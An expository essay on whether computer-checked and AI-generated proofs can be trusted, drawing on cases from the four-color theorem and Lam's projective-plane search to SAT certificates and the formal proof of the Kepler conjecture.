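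2U − I + 99

If there is no swap, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1. If the program then steps back, I also falls by 1, so the quantity changes by −2 + 1 = −1. If the swap is at the start of the list, I rises by 1 instead, and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity cannot fall forever, so the program stops.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis answered that this proved their point. Maurer had kept thinking about the program because it was short, clean and interesting, and they doubted he would have done the same for a report-writing program buried in an accounting system. This is a good answer to the story, but it does not address the comparison with compilers, because people trust a compiler without finding its output interesting.

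The 1979 paper had predicted that for a real program the message would never read "VERIFIED," and had warned that formal proofs would be impossibly long, quoting an estimate of 2,000 pages for one conjecture of Ramanujan's. Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, cited formal proofs about optimizing compilers and parts of operating systems. They explained that a formal proof, like any other, can use lemmas that someone has already proved instead of starting again from the axioms. But they agreed that proof is a social activity, and they thought formal checking should support it. Crediting the sociologist Donald MacKenzie among others, they suggested separating two jobs that proofs have traditionally done together. A computer would certify that a statement is true, and people would look for an explanation.

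Looking back on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport said that "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" made excellent observations but presented the debate as a choice between sensible engineering and the most naive version of verification.

Shared formal libraries now supply part of the social process that De Millo and colleagues found missing in 1979. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the largest Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in details. New versions of Lean could break existing definitions and theorems, so people had to keep repairing old work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe the pleasure of discovering, while formalizing by hand, that a concept could be more elegant or more useful. This is much like the rephrasing and generalizing that De Millo and colleagues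 described. Reuse also helps expose badly chosen definitions. The kernel accepts them as readily as good ones, but someone who tries to build on one will often notice that it does not behave as expected.

None of this happens automatically when a proof passes the checker. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on packing spheres in higher dimensions that another team was already formalizing. That team found the AI-written code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and continued with their own version, still with a good deal of help from AI. Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines over 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a slower project to formalize a more modern proof, praised the result and continued his project.

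The charge of blind faith also returned in 2026. In October OpenAI released 722 articles with new results, many accompanied by Lean proofs. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, responded in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes claims that have passed Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." He thinks he will not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. In his view, a proof checker automates some of the skepticism that mathematicians practice on each other but is an unsatisfying substitute for it.

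Mathematicians know rather little by Friedman's standard, since they constantly use theorems whose proofs they have not read. Relying on Lean also requires less deference than relying on an expert, because a doubter can run the check again. But Friedman is right that something has changed, because when mathematicians cite a colleague's theorem, somebody has normally read the proof and can answer questions about it. If nobody has read a machine-written proof, Hardwig's chain of trust ends with a program instead of a person who holds the evidence.

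### Who resisted, and what they wanted instead

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), MacKenzie traced these disputes and found two ideals of proof in use at once: arguments that persuade mathematicians and formal proofs that machines check. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he had linked persuasive arguments to the authority of mathematics and formal proofs to that of logic. The main pressure for machine checking came from the need to predict how computers would behave when lives or national security depended on them, and organizations such as the US National Security Agency became involved. Most pure mathematicians had no such need, which may help explain why many of them saw little reason to change.

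Age seems to have mattered too. Appel recalled a talk Haken's son gave about the proof at Berkeley in 1977, in an account that Secco and Pereira take from MacKenzie's book. Listeners over forty could not be convinced that a computer proof could be correct, while those under forty doubted that anyone could get 700 pages of hand calculation right. One audience is weak evidence of a generational divide, but Schmidt did later find an error in the hand calculations.

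The objections also varied by field. Mathematicians complained that the proof had no visible structure, while graph theorists answered that other proofs in their field were about as complicated. Some computer scientists objected that nobody had formally verified the programs. Appel thought this was too much to ask. In 1984 he wrote that most mathematicians who knew computers would be satisfied with a copy of the program, a way to check the inputs, and output showing it had run to the end. Anyone still worried, he added, could write another program. He called this an "easily replicable proof."

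Gonthier's formal proof met the computer scientists' demand, but it could not supply the missing structure. MacKenzie concluded that mechanizing proof does not remove the need to trust collective human judgment. He also warned verification specialists against the claims of certainty that customers and regulators tempted them to make.

### Certainty without understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that he thought the four-color controversy reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof. Similarly, he wrote that beginners with computers often print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want it.

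Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that theorems are a means to that. His example was the derivative, which can be thought of as the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, or the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. He remembered working to absorb each of these ways of thinking, but the differences between them start to disappear once people translate them into precise formal definitions. A formal proof can therefore be complete and still leave out much of what a mathematician would want to learn from it.

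Thurston's interpretation is only partly right historically, since some of the audience in Toronto and Robertson's team had doubts about correctness. It fits better after 2005, when people still complained even though there was little left to doubt. Computational Complexity's *Computer Assisted Proofs* (2013) reviews the usual objections and dismisses the one about hand checking, because the blogger trusts a computer more than a person. He finds the objection that we do not know why the theorem is true more reasonable.

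*Explanation* (2023) uses triangles to illustrate how a valid proof can fail to explain its result. In any triangle, the three lines that cut the sides in half at right angles meet at a single point, and a short proof shows why. If someone instead drew 1,482 triangles and checked them one by one, we would feel that the coincidence still needed explaining. The proof of the four-color theorem leaves people with the same feeling about its 1,482 configurations. The comparison is slightly unfair, because checking 1,482 triangles would prove nothing about other triangles, whereas the configurations cover every map.

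Thurston had been responding to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they answered that understanding comes on many levels. They thought that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience, and that his conclusions applied more to education than to research. *Passages of Proof* adds that judging proofs by how much insight they give is partly subjective. Swart had already argued in 1980 that if the four-color proof fails to explain its result, then so does every proof by exhaustion, and mathematicians accept those.

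There may also be no better proof to find. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Otherwise, a computer could use the length of any statement to work out a limit on the length of its shortest proof, then test every possible proof up to that limit to decide whether the statement has one. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for mathematics in general. Nobody knows whether the four-color theorem is one of these statements. Stewart, one of the proof's early critics, warned that it is probably naive to expect an intellectually satisfying proof of every provable theorem. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes him alongside Paul Erdős, who wrote in 1991 that he would be happier with a computer-free proof but that "beggars cannot be choosers," so he would accept the existing one.

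These replies give people reasons to accept a proof that does not explain its result, but neither the replies nor a proof checker supplies the explanation. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in November 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao ordered three results announced on the same day by how far people had "digested" them. A readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid, can break down came first. A readable but incomplete proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which allow for friction in the fluid, came second. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code, came last.

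A more certain result can be less well understood. Of the three results, the one that Lean had fully checked was the least understood on this scale. The Riemann proof is also harder to understand than Appel and Haken's, whose readers could follow the plan and had to trust the computer for the cases, because the Lean code came with no written account of the plan.

Critics have asked whether solving a problem by computer advances mathematics. After OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, one reader of Computational Complexity commented that the company had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether the same was true of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s. A third answered that Perelman had introduced techniques that other mathematicians later used. A commenter also recommended a statement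 on AI and mathematics by Fields Medal winners to explain the criticism of OpenAI.

Avigad and colleagues apply a similar test to formalization. They would like nearly all of mathematics formalized, but they oppose calls to do this as fast as possible. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable only if it helps people do more mathematics. They fear that a rushed effort would spend millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses, discourage good research, and set the field back decades. In their words, "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They accept that a formal proof that only confirms a result is worth more when the result is new. The Lean proof left little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, although they found the written version mostly incomprehensible.

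They think machine-made results can be easier to learn from than this. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Both added to mathematicians' understanding, they write, and others have since built on them.

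## Is it enough to run the computation again with different software?

In 1984 Appel suggested that anyone who still doubted a computer proof could write another program. Students did this for the 1997 proof of the four-color theorem and confirmed it. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the programs could have gone wrong in the same way. Three separate computer searches on one geometry problem all gave the same answer, but their details did not match.

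### The search for a projective plane of order 10

A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. In a plane of order n, every line has n + 1 points, and there are n² + n + 1 points in total. The plane of order 2 has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Mathematicians can construct a plane of order n whenever n is a prime or a power of a prime, and they have proved that there is none of order 6. Order 10 was the first that they could not settle by theory. A plane of that order would have 111 points and 111 lines.

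We can write such a plane as a grid of zeros and ones. Each row is a line, each column is a point, and a 1 means that the point is on the line. Adding rows together, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0, gives further rows called codewords. The weight of a codeword is the number of ones in it. Let w₁₂ be the number of codewords of weight 12, and so on. Edward Assmus and H. F. Mattson showed that any plane of order 10 would have to satisfy

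w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675

By the mid-1980s, computer searches had shown that a plane of order 10 would have no codewords of weight 12, 15 or 16. It would therefore have exactly 24,675 codewords of weight 19, so showing that no such codeword can exist would rule out the plane.

Lam, Thiel and Swiercz (1989), in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10*, reported a search for these codewords. Each codeword picks out 19 points of the plane. Six lines would each pass through five of those points, and there are 66 ways to arrange these lines. Theory eliminated 21 of the arrangements and left 45 for the computer. The programs extended these to about 640,000 partial planes and tried to complete each one. The easier cases took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780 minicomputer, and the eight hardest took about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer. None of the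 partial planes could be completed.

Clement Lam did not think his team's computer search was a proof in the traditional sense. In *Is This Really the End?* he called it an experimental result that "desperately needs an independent verification." The CRAY reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours, typically by changing a bit in its memory, so Lam expected two or three errors during the search. His team found one by chance. After a hardware failure, Nick Patterson, who looked after the CRAY runs, reran the last thousand partial planes and got a different count for the final one. Lam asked how people should receive a proof that is "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors."

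He did not think these errors had hidden a plane. If a plane existed, the search could have reached it from 24,675 partial planes. At worst, these would all be copies of one another, and the program, which discards copies, would have examined only one. Even then, a random error would have had about one chance in half a million of affecting it.

This argument is convincing for random errors, but it does not cover mistakes in the programs, which Lam and colleagues considered by far the most common kind. A programming mistake could make the search skip the same partial plane on every run. To guard against this, they ran a second, simpler program on a few partial planes and compared the counts. They also worked out in advance how many times the main program should generate each partial plane. They found no sign of an error and kept a careful log, hoping someone else would repeat the work.

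### Three searches with different counts

D. J. Roy repeated the search in 2011 for a master's thesis at Carleton University and also found no plane. *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes a third search, which found none either. The earlier teams had written special search programs, but Bright's team translated the problem into logic and gave it to a general-purpose program called a SAT solver.

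However, Bright's team disagreed with Lam's about the number of partial planes in eight of the 45 cases. In seven of these, Lam's team had counted 2,631 too many in total, which would only have wasted time. In the eighth, they had counted 5,958 where Bright's team found 8,040, so they may never have examined a quarter of that case. Because the errors nearly cancel out, Lam's total for the 45 cases, 639,624, differs from Bright's, 639,075, by less than 0.1%.

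Roy's total matched neither of the others. In a 2026 talk, *Can We Trust the Machine?*, Bright showed a partial plane with 51 columns that Roy's search had supposedly proved impossible. Nobody knows what caused these discrepancies, because the code and data from both earlier searches are gone.

The results of the first search and of the search meant to confirm it both contained errors, yet both searches reached the right answer. This can easily happen when people look for something that does not exist, because a program that skips half the cases will also find nothing. Intermediate counts are a better test, because two programs with unrelated bugs would rarely produce the same wrong number. For example, all three searches counted 66 starting arrangements, which is good evidence that 66 is correct.

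### How shared errors weaken agreement

Suppose two programs each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 case in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each program's errors are shared, perhaps because both programmers misread the same sentence. The shared errors affect 0.1% of cases, and each program makes independent errors in another 0.9%. The chance that both are wrong becomes

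0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 cases in 10,000. Most of the errors are still independent, but the programs now agree on a wrong answer about eleven times as often.

Adding a third program may not help much. Three independent programs would all be wrong in one case in a million. But if the third program also makes the errors the first two have in common, all three will still be wrong in at least one case in a thousand.

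Making each program more accurate does not solve the problem either. If each one errs in only 0.1% of cases and a tenth of the errors are still shared, both are wrong in about 1 case in 10,000. That is better than before, but still 100 times what we would expect if the errors were independent. As the programs improve, shared mistakes account for more of the remaining risk.

### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

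Engineers faced this question in practice with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method should make systems much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

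Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary missile defense system. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

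Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. One of the Irvine programs failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 tests that one of the Virginia programs failed.

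The students had made some of the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they make at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Another is that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

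The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Shape of Code reports that later studies also found shared mistakes, though in varying amounts. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at the extremely high reliability needed in software that lives depend on.

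In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs were in Pascal, Python and Rust, but using different languages did not help much. By Shape of Code's count, at least two Pascal programs failed together on 426 tests, and the figure was 424 for both Python and Rust, so on nearly all of the 429 tests, at least two programs in each language failed. Many of the failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

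Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. So a second or third program is worth having, but calculations of its value should not assume that the errors are independent. This matters for mathematics too, because two programs written from the same paper will both inherit any mistake in it.

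### A faulty determinant

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because if two programs give different answers, at least one must be wrong. *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (Durán, Pérez and Varona, 2014) describes how such a disagreement saved the three from a false result. They were looking for counterexamples to some conjectures of their own, which meant calculating many determinants (a determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers). One of them used the program Mathematica and found what seemed to be several counterexamples. Another checked them with a rival program, Maple, and found that none of them were counterexamples.

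The three mathematicians rechecked their own methods from scratch before they blamed the software. They became more certain it was at fault when Mathematica also produced "counterexamples" to a theorem from 1961 and gave different answers to the same question. For one table of 14 rows and 14 columns, it gave about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the first time and about −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the second. The correct value is about 2.0 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. Every number in the table was a whole number, so rounding did not cause the errors.

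The three mathematicians reported the bug in October 2013, and it was still there in the version released the following June. A reply in the Wolfram Community thread *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* later said that the company had fixed the bugs described in the article.

Durán and colleagues advised mathematicians to use at least two systems when they cannot easily verify an answer without a computer. But their article includes a case in which this would have failed. Both Mathematica and Maple gave zero for the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| as x and y each run from 0 to 1. The integral must be positive, because the quantity being integrated is never negative and is almost always positive. The correct value is 4/π, or about 1.27.

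The free system SageMath calculates the disputed determinant correctly, but it has had a determinant bug of its own. *Beyond the Black Box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes a version that never finished the calculation for tables with 51 to 63 rows. Because the code was public, a user could trace the fault, and another developer approved the repair two days after the first report. As a test, SageMath now also multiplies a random table by itself and checks that the determinant of the result is the square of the original determinant, as it always should be. Like the predicted counts in Lam's search, this test can expose an error without a second program.

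### How a certificate works

When a search finds something, anyone can examine it. A completed projective plane would itself have been the proof, and a person could have checked it in an afternoon or so. It is less obvious what a program could output to show that nothing exists, but a SAT solver can record how it derived a contradiction from the assumption that the object exists.

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on statements that can each be true or false, and looks for a way to meet all the conditions at once. Here is a small problem with two statements, a and b. The first four lines are the conditions, and the rest are the certificate.

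1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b
5. a (from lines 1 and 2)
6. not a (from lines 3 and 4)
7. contradiction (from lines 5 and 6)

Line 5 follows because b is either true or false. If b is false, line 1 requires a to be true, and if b is true, line 2 does. So a must be true either way. Line 6 follows the same way, because line 3 requires a to be false if b is false, and line 4 does if b is true. Lines 5 and 6 cannot both hold, so no values of a and b meet all four conditions.

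Both deductions use a rule called resolution. When one line contains a statement and another contains its negation, we can combine the two lines and leave out both the statement and its negation. A reader can check the certificate by confirming that each new line follows from the lines it cites. With two statements, we could have tried all four combinations of true and false, but each extra statement doubles the number of combinations. A certificate can be much shorter than the full list.

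### The 200-terabyte proof

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

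The logical version of the problem has one statement for each number, which is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple gives two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, at least one of the three statements must be true, so that the numbers are not all in the second group, and at least one must be false, so that they are not all in the first.

The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²), and a computer can check such a division in a second. Showing that no such division exists for the numbers up to 7,825 was much harder, since there are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to divide them. Heule's team split the problem into a million smaller ones and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes. It was too large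 to share even after compression, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it.

They could explain the last step. The number 7,825 belongs to two triples, because

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² = 625² + 7,800²

Every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other, so 7,825 completes a Pythagorean triple whichever group it joins. We know this about the four numbers only because a computer worked through the possibilities. Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a human reader, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information."

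Heule's team checked the certificate with a standard program, but nobody had proved that program correct. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp addressed this in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) by designing a format in which each step lists the earlier lines it needs, in the right order, so that the checker never has to search for them. A complete checker for this format takes only 25 lines of Python. They then used Coq, the proof assistant Gonthier used for his four-color proof, to produce a checker that was formally proved correct, and confirmed the 200-terabyte proof with it.

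### Less trust, but not always less work

Someone who relies on a rerun has to trust that the second search program is complete, or at least that it does not miss the same cases as the first. Search programs have to be fast, which makes them complicated, and the three searches for a projective plane show how easily they can go wrong. With a certificate, bugs in the solver or a flipped bit in memory do not matter, because the checker should reject any step where a mistake leaves a gap in the argument. People only have to trust the checker, which can be short enough to read or come with a formal proof. Checkers can share errors too, and a false proof has passed two Lean kernels, but a checker has far fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed than a search program.

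A certificate reduces how much has to be taken on trust, but it may not reduce computing time. A certificate that the object being searched for doesn't exist can be as long as the search that produced it. In the search by Bright and colleagues, the main certificates came to 110 tebibytes (about 120 terabytes), and checking took 33,000 hours of processor time, compared with roughly 15,000 for solving. Certificates for smaller problems are more manageable. Bright also described a 5.8-gibibyte certificate, which a computer can check in six hours, for the result that among any 28 points, some joined by lines, there must be three that are all joined to each other or eight with no lines between them.

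A certificate also cannot show that the conditions given to the solver describe the intended problem. If someone leaves out a triple or adds a wrong condition, the solver and the checker will both use the faulty conditions, just as the students and coding agents all used one specification. For the Pythagorean triples, the program that writes the conditions is only 19 lines long, short enough to check by reading. In 2018, Cruz-Filipe and the same two coauthors also published a formal verification of the solution.

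Lam's problem does not yet have a complete formal proof. The 2020 work relies on a theorem from a 1974 doctoral thesis that nobody has formalized, and on scripts that nobody has formally verified. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), which covers one of the other weights with about a terabyte of certificates, proposes completing the proof by formally deriving the conditions given to the solver from the definition of a projective plane. In August 2026 Bright said that people still had to take those conditions on trust, and hoped that someone would eventually verify them in a proof assistant such as Lean.

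## How did formal proof settle the doubts about the Kepler conjecture?

Unlike Lam's problem, the Kepler conjecture now has a formal proof that covers both the mathematics and the computing. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but it depended on so much computing that the referees gave up checking it. Hales and a large team then spent more than eleven years producing the formal proof.

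### What Hales and Ferguson proved

The density of a packing is the share of space that the balls fill. In Kepler's arrangement, the centers of the balls lie at the corners of cubes and in the middle of their faces. Balls of radius 1 touch along the diagonal of each face, so the diagonal is 4 and the side of the cube is 2√2. Each cube contains an eighth of a ball at each of its eight corners and half a ball on each of its six faces, which adds up to four balls. The density is therefore

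4 × (4π/3) ÷ (2√2)³ = π/√18 ≈ 0.74

Hales and Ferguson had to show that no other packing, however irregular, is denser. Like Appel and Haken, they worked out what a counterexample would have to look like. Hales (2024) describes the main steps in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Hales and Ferguson first divided space into cells that depend on the packing, which reduced the problem to a single ball and its close neighbors. The pattern of neighbors forms a network of points and lines, and a counterexample would have to contain one of a finite list of networks. A computer produced the list of about 5,000 networks and then had to rule them out one at a time.

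Each network puts conditions on distances and angles, and many of these conditions are awkward to work with. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, use a tiny example to show how the computer simplified them. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Write y for x², and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. The conditions become

x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 4

Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first, so no such x and y exist. Computers are good at problems like this, called linear programs, in which the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by fixed numbers. The proof needed about 100,000 linear programs.

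The proof also needed about a thousand inequalities that the computer could not simplify in this way. Hales and Ferguson used interval arithmetic for these. A program stores two numbers that π must lie between, such as 3.14 and 3.15, instead of rounding it to a single number, so rounding cannot make a false inequality look true. But the ranges often come out too wide. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with x − x, which is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats the two x's as separate ranges finds only that the answer is between −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x in half narrows this to between −½ and ½. To prove a difficult inequality, the programs had to keep cutting the ranges, sometimes in six variables at once. Hales and Ferguson each wrote their own version of the programs and compared the results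 to catch bugs.

### Ninety-nine percent certain

The problem already had a bad reputation. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, had claimed a proof, and Hales had published counterexamples to it. After that dispute, Hales hoped a journal would publish the new proof quickly.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, gave the proof to twelve referees. Most of the review took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. Since the referees could not read all the code, they tested particular claims, ran computer experiments and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each step. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, they ended up 99% certain that the proof was correct. Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that later published the formal proof, said in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the referees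 thought the proof seemed to work but did not have the time or energy to check everything.

The state of the code made their job much harder. Hales had posted more than 50,000 lines in several programming languages, and Ferguson had written another 137,000, though many of those were copies. By comparison, the computer part of the 1997 proof of the four-color theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines of C. The Kepler calculations also involved thousands of separate runs over four years. Hales and colleagues admit that some were still hard to find a decade later, and that one calculation cited in the proof can't be found by searching the project's website.

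The 99% is best read as an expression of confidence, since nobody calculated it. The editors who published the full proof wrote that every claim the referees tested was essentially correct. That is good evidence that the approach works, but spot checks can easily miss an isolated gap. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a referee who tests 300 at random has only a 30% chance of finding it.

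While writing out the proof in more detail after publication, Hales found a gap in the hardest part of the text. The original had assumed, without fully justifying it, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. The gap could be repaired, in about 13 pages, so the referees had been right to believe the theorem without certifying the proof.

The *Annals* published a version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it. Newspapers and journals had reported that the *Annals* would attach a note saying that parts of the paper were impossible to check, but according to MathWorld, no such note appeared. The editors instead issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs. Under this policy, referees might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine what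 the authors had done to prevent errors.

When the proof was new, Robert Connelly of Cornell University had similarly suggested in American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing* that checking it might be more like replicating an experiment than reading a proof line by line. Hales wanted more certainty than that.

### How a kernel checks a proof

A proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking it. The part that helps people find proofs searches libraries and fills in routine steps. It is large and complicated, and it may contain bugs. A small kernel does the checking, and a statement becomes a theorem only once the kernel has accepted every step that leads to it.

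Here is a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A," in a simplified version of the logic behind HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales chose. The statement to the right of ⊢ follows from any assumptions to the left.

1. A and B ⊢ A and B (an assumption follows from itself)
2. A and B ⊢ A (take the first half of line 1)
3. A and B ⊢ B (take the second half of line 1)
4. A and B ⊢ B and A (join lines 3 and 2)
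5. ⊢ if A and B, then B and A (move the assumption of line 4 to the right)

To produce line 2, the kernel checks that the right-hand side of line 1 has the form "something and something," then copies the first part and keeps the assumption. To produce line 4, it joins the right-hand sides of two earlier lines and keeps the assumptions of both. Line 5 has nothing to the left of the sign, so its statement holds without any assumptions.

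The kernel does all this by comparing symbols, so it doesn't matter whether A is a fact about spheres or about whole numbers. If someone tries to derive A from "A or B" using the rule for line 2, the kernel rejects the step because the rule requires "and."

HOL Light's actual rules are more basic than these, so each line above would take several kernel steps. It has ten rules and three axioms, and its kernel is only a few hundred lines of code. The rest of the system can create a theorem only by calling the kernel to apply a rule. Computer scientists call this design the LCF approach, after a program from the 1970s. A bug in the search tools may waste a user's time, but it should not produce a false theorem unless the kernel is faulty too.

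LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes a related design rule, de Bruijn's criterion, as keeping the verifier independent of whatever generated the proof. The rule is named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created Automath, an early proof-checking system, in 1967, according to Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*. In Lean, a proof is a small program. The proof above would be a program that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the program returns a proof of "B and A." Lean can also export the proof so that a kernel written by somebody else can check it again.

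For the person writing it, the main drawback of a formal proof is its length. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the ordinary proof. The written part of the Kepler proof is about 300 pages, or 12,000 lines at 40 lines a page. The formal proof has about 500,000 lines, so the factor is roughly 40. The comparison is inexact because the formal proof also covers calculations that the 300 pages leave to a computer. A commenter on Computational Complexity reported much higher factors, around 1,000, for some results about Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer.

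### The Flyspeck project

Hales announced the project in January 2003. He called it Flyspeck because the word contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler." He later wrote that he had started it out of frustration, "in an effort to bypass the referees," although he also expected formal proof to become important to mathematics.

The team reworked the 1998 proof rather than simply copying it into a proof assistant. As Hales spelled out the missing details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007, Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of dividing up space. It required more cases and longer calculations but made the text much shorter, so Hales rewrote the proof around it. He also borrowed hypermaps from Gonthier's four-color proof. The team eventually replaced all the inequalities as well.

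Hales and colleagues therefore say they cannot claim to have verified the original proof or its code. They proved the Kepler conjecture by a different argument with the same general outline. *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) says that the project "completely resolves the question of whether the proof is valid." This is true of the new proof, but nobody has formally checked the original, which exhausted the referees.

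The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most serious was the gap in the hardest part of the text. They also found a bug in the Java program that had listed the possible networks. The 1998 calculation happened not to run the faulty lines, so its list was complete, but the same bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two networks. A missing network could have hidden a counterexample. The original list also contained duplicates and networks that did not belong there. These were harmless, and a formally verified program cut the list from 5,128 to 2,771.

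The team used two methods to avoid trusting the programs that did the calculations. For the linear programs, they used certificates. An ordinary program looked for a way to combine the conditions into a contradiction, much like adding x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4 in the earlier example. HOL Light then only had to do the addition, and it checked all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours.

The inequalities took much longer because HOL Light had to prove every piece of arithmetic as a theorem through its kernel, instead of using the computer's fast built-in arithmetic. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the software for this part, sped it up by giving HOL Light large addition and multiplication tables, so that it could look up results it had already proved. The inequalities still took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

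The formal statement of the theorem is short enough to read. It says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centers of balls. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so we can divide by r³ to get the density, which is at most π/√18 + c/r. The extra term allows for balls near the surface and shrinks to zero as the sphere grows. Hales and the team chose to count centers so that the statement would not mention volume. A reader who wants to know whether they proved the right theorem does not have to study a definition of volume first.

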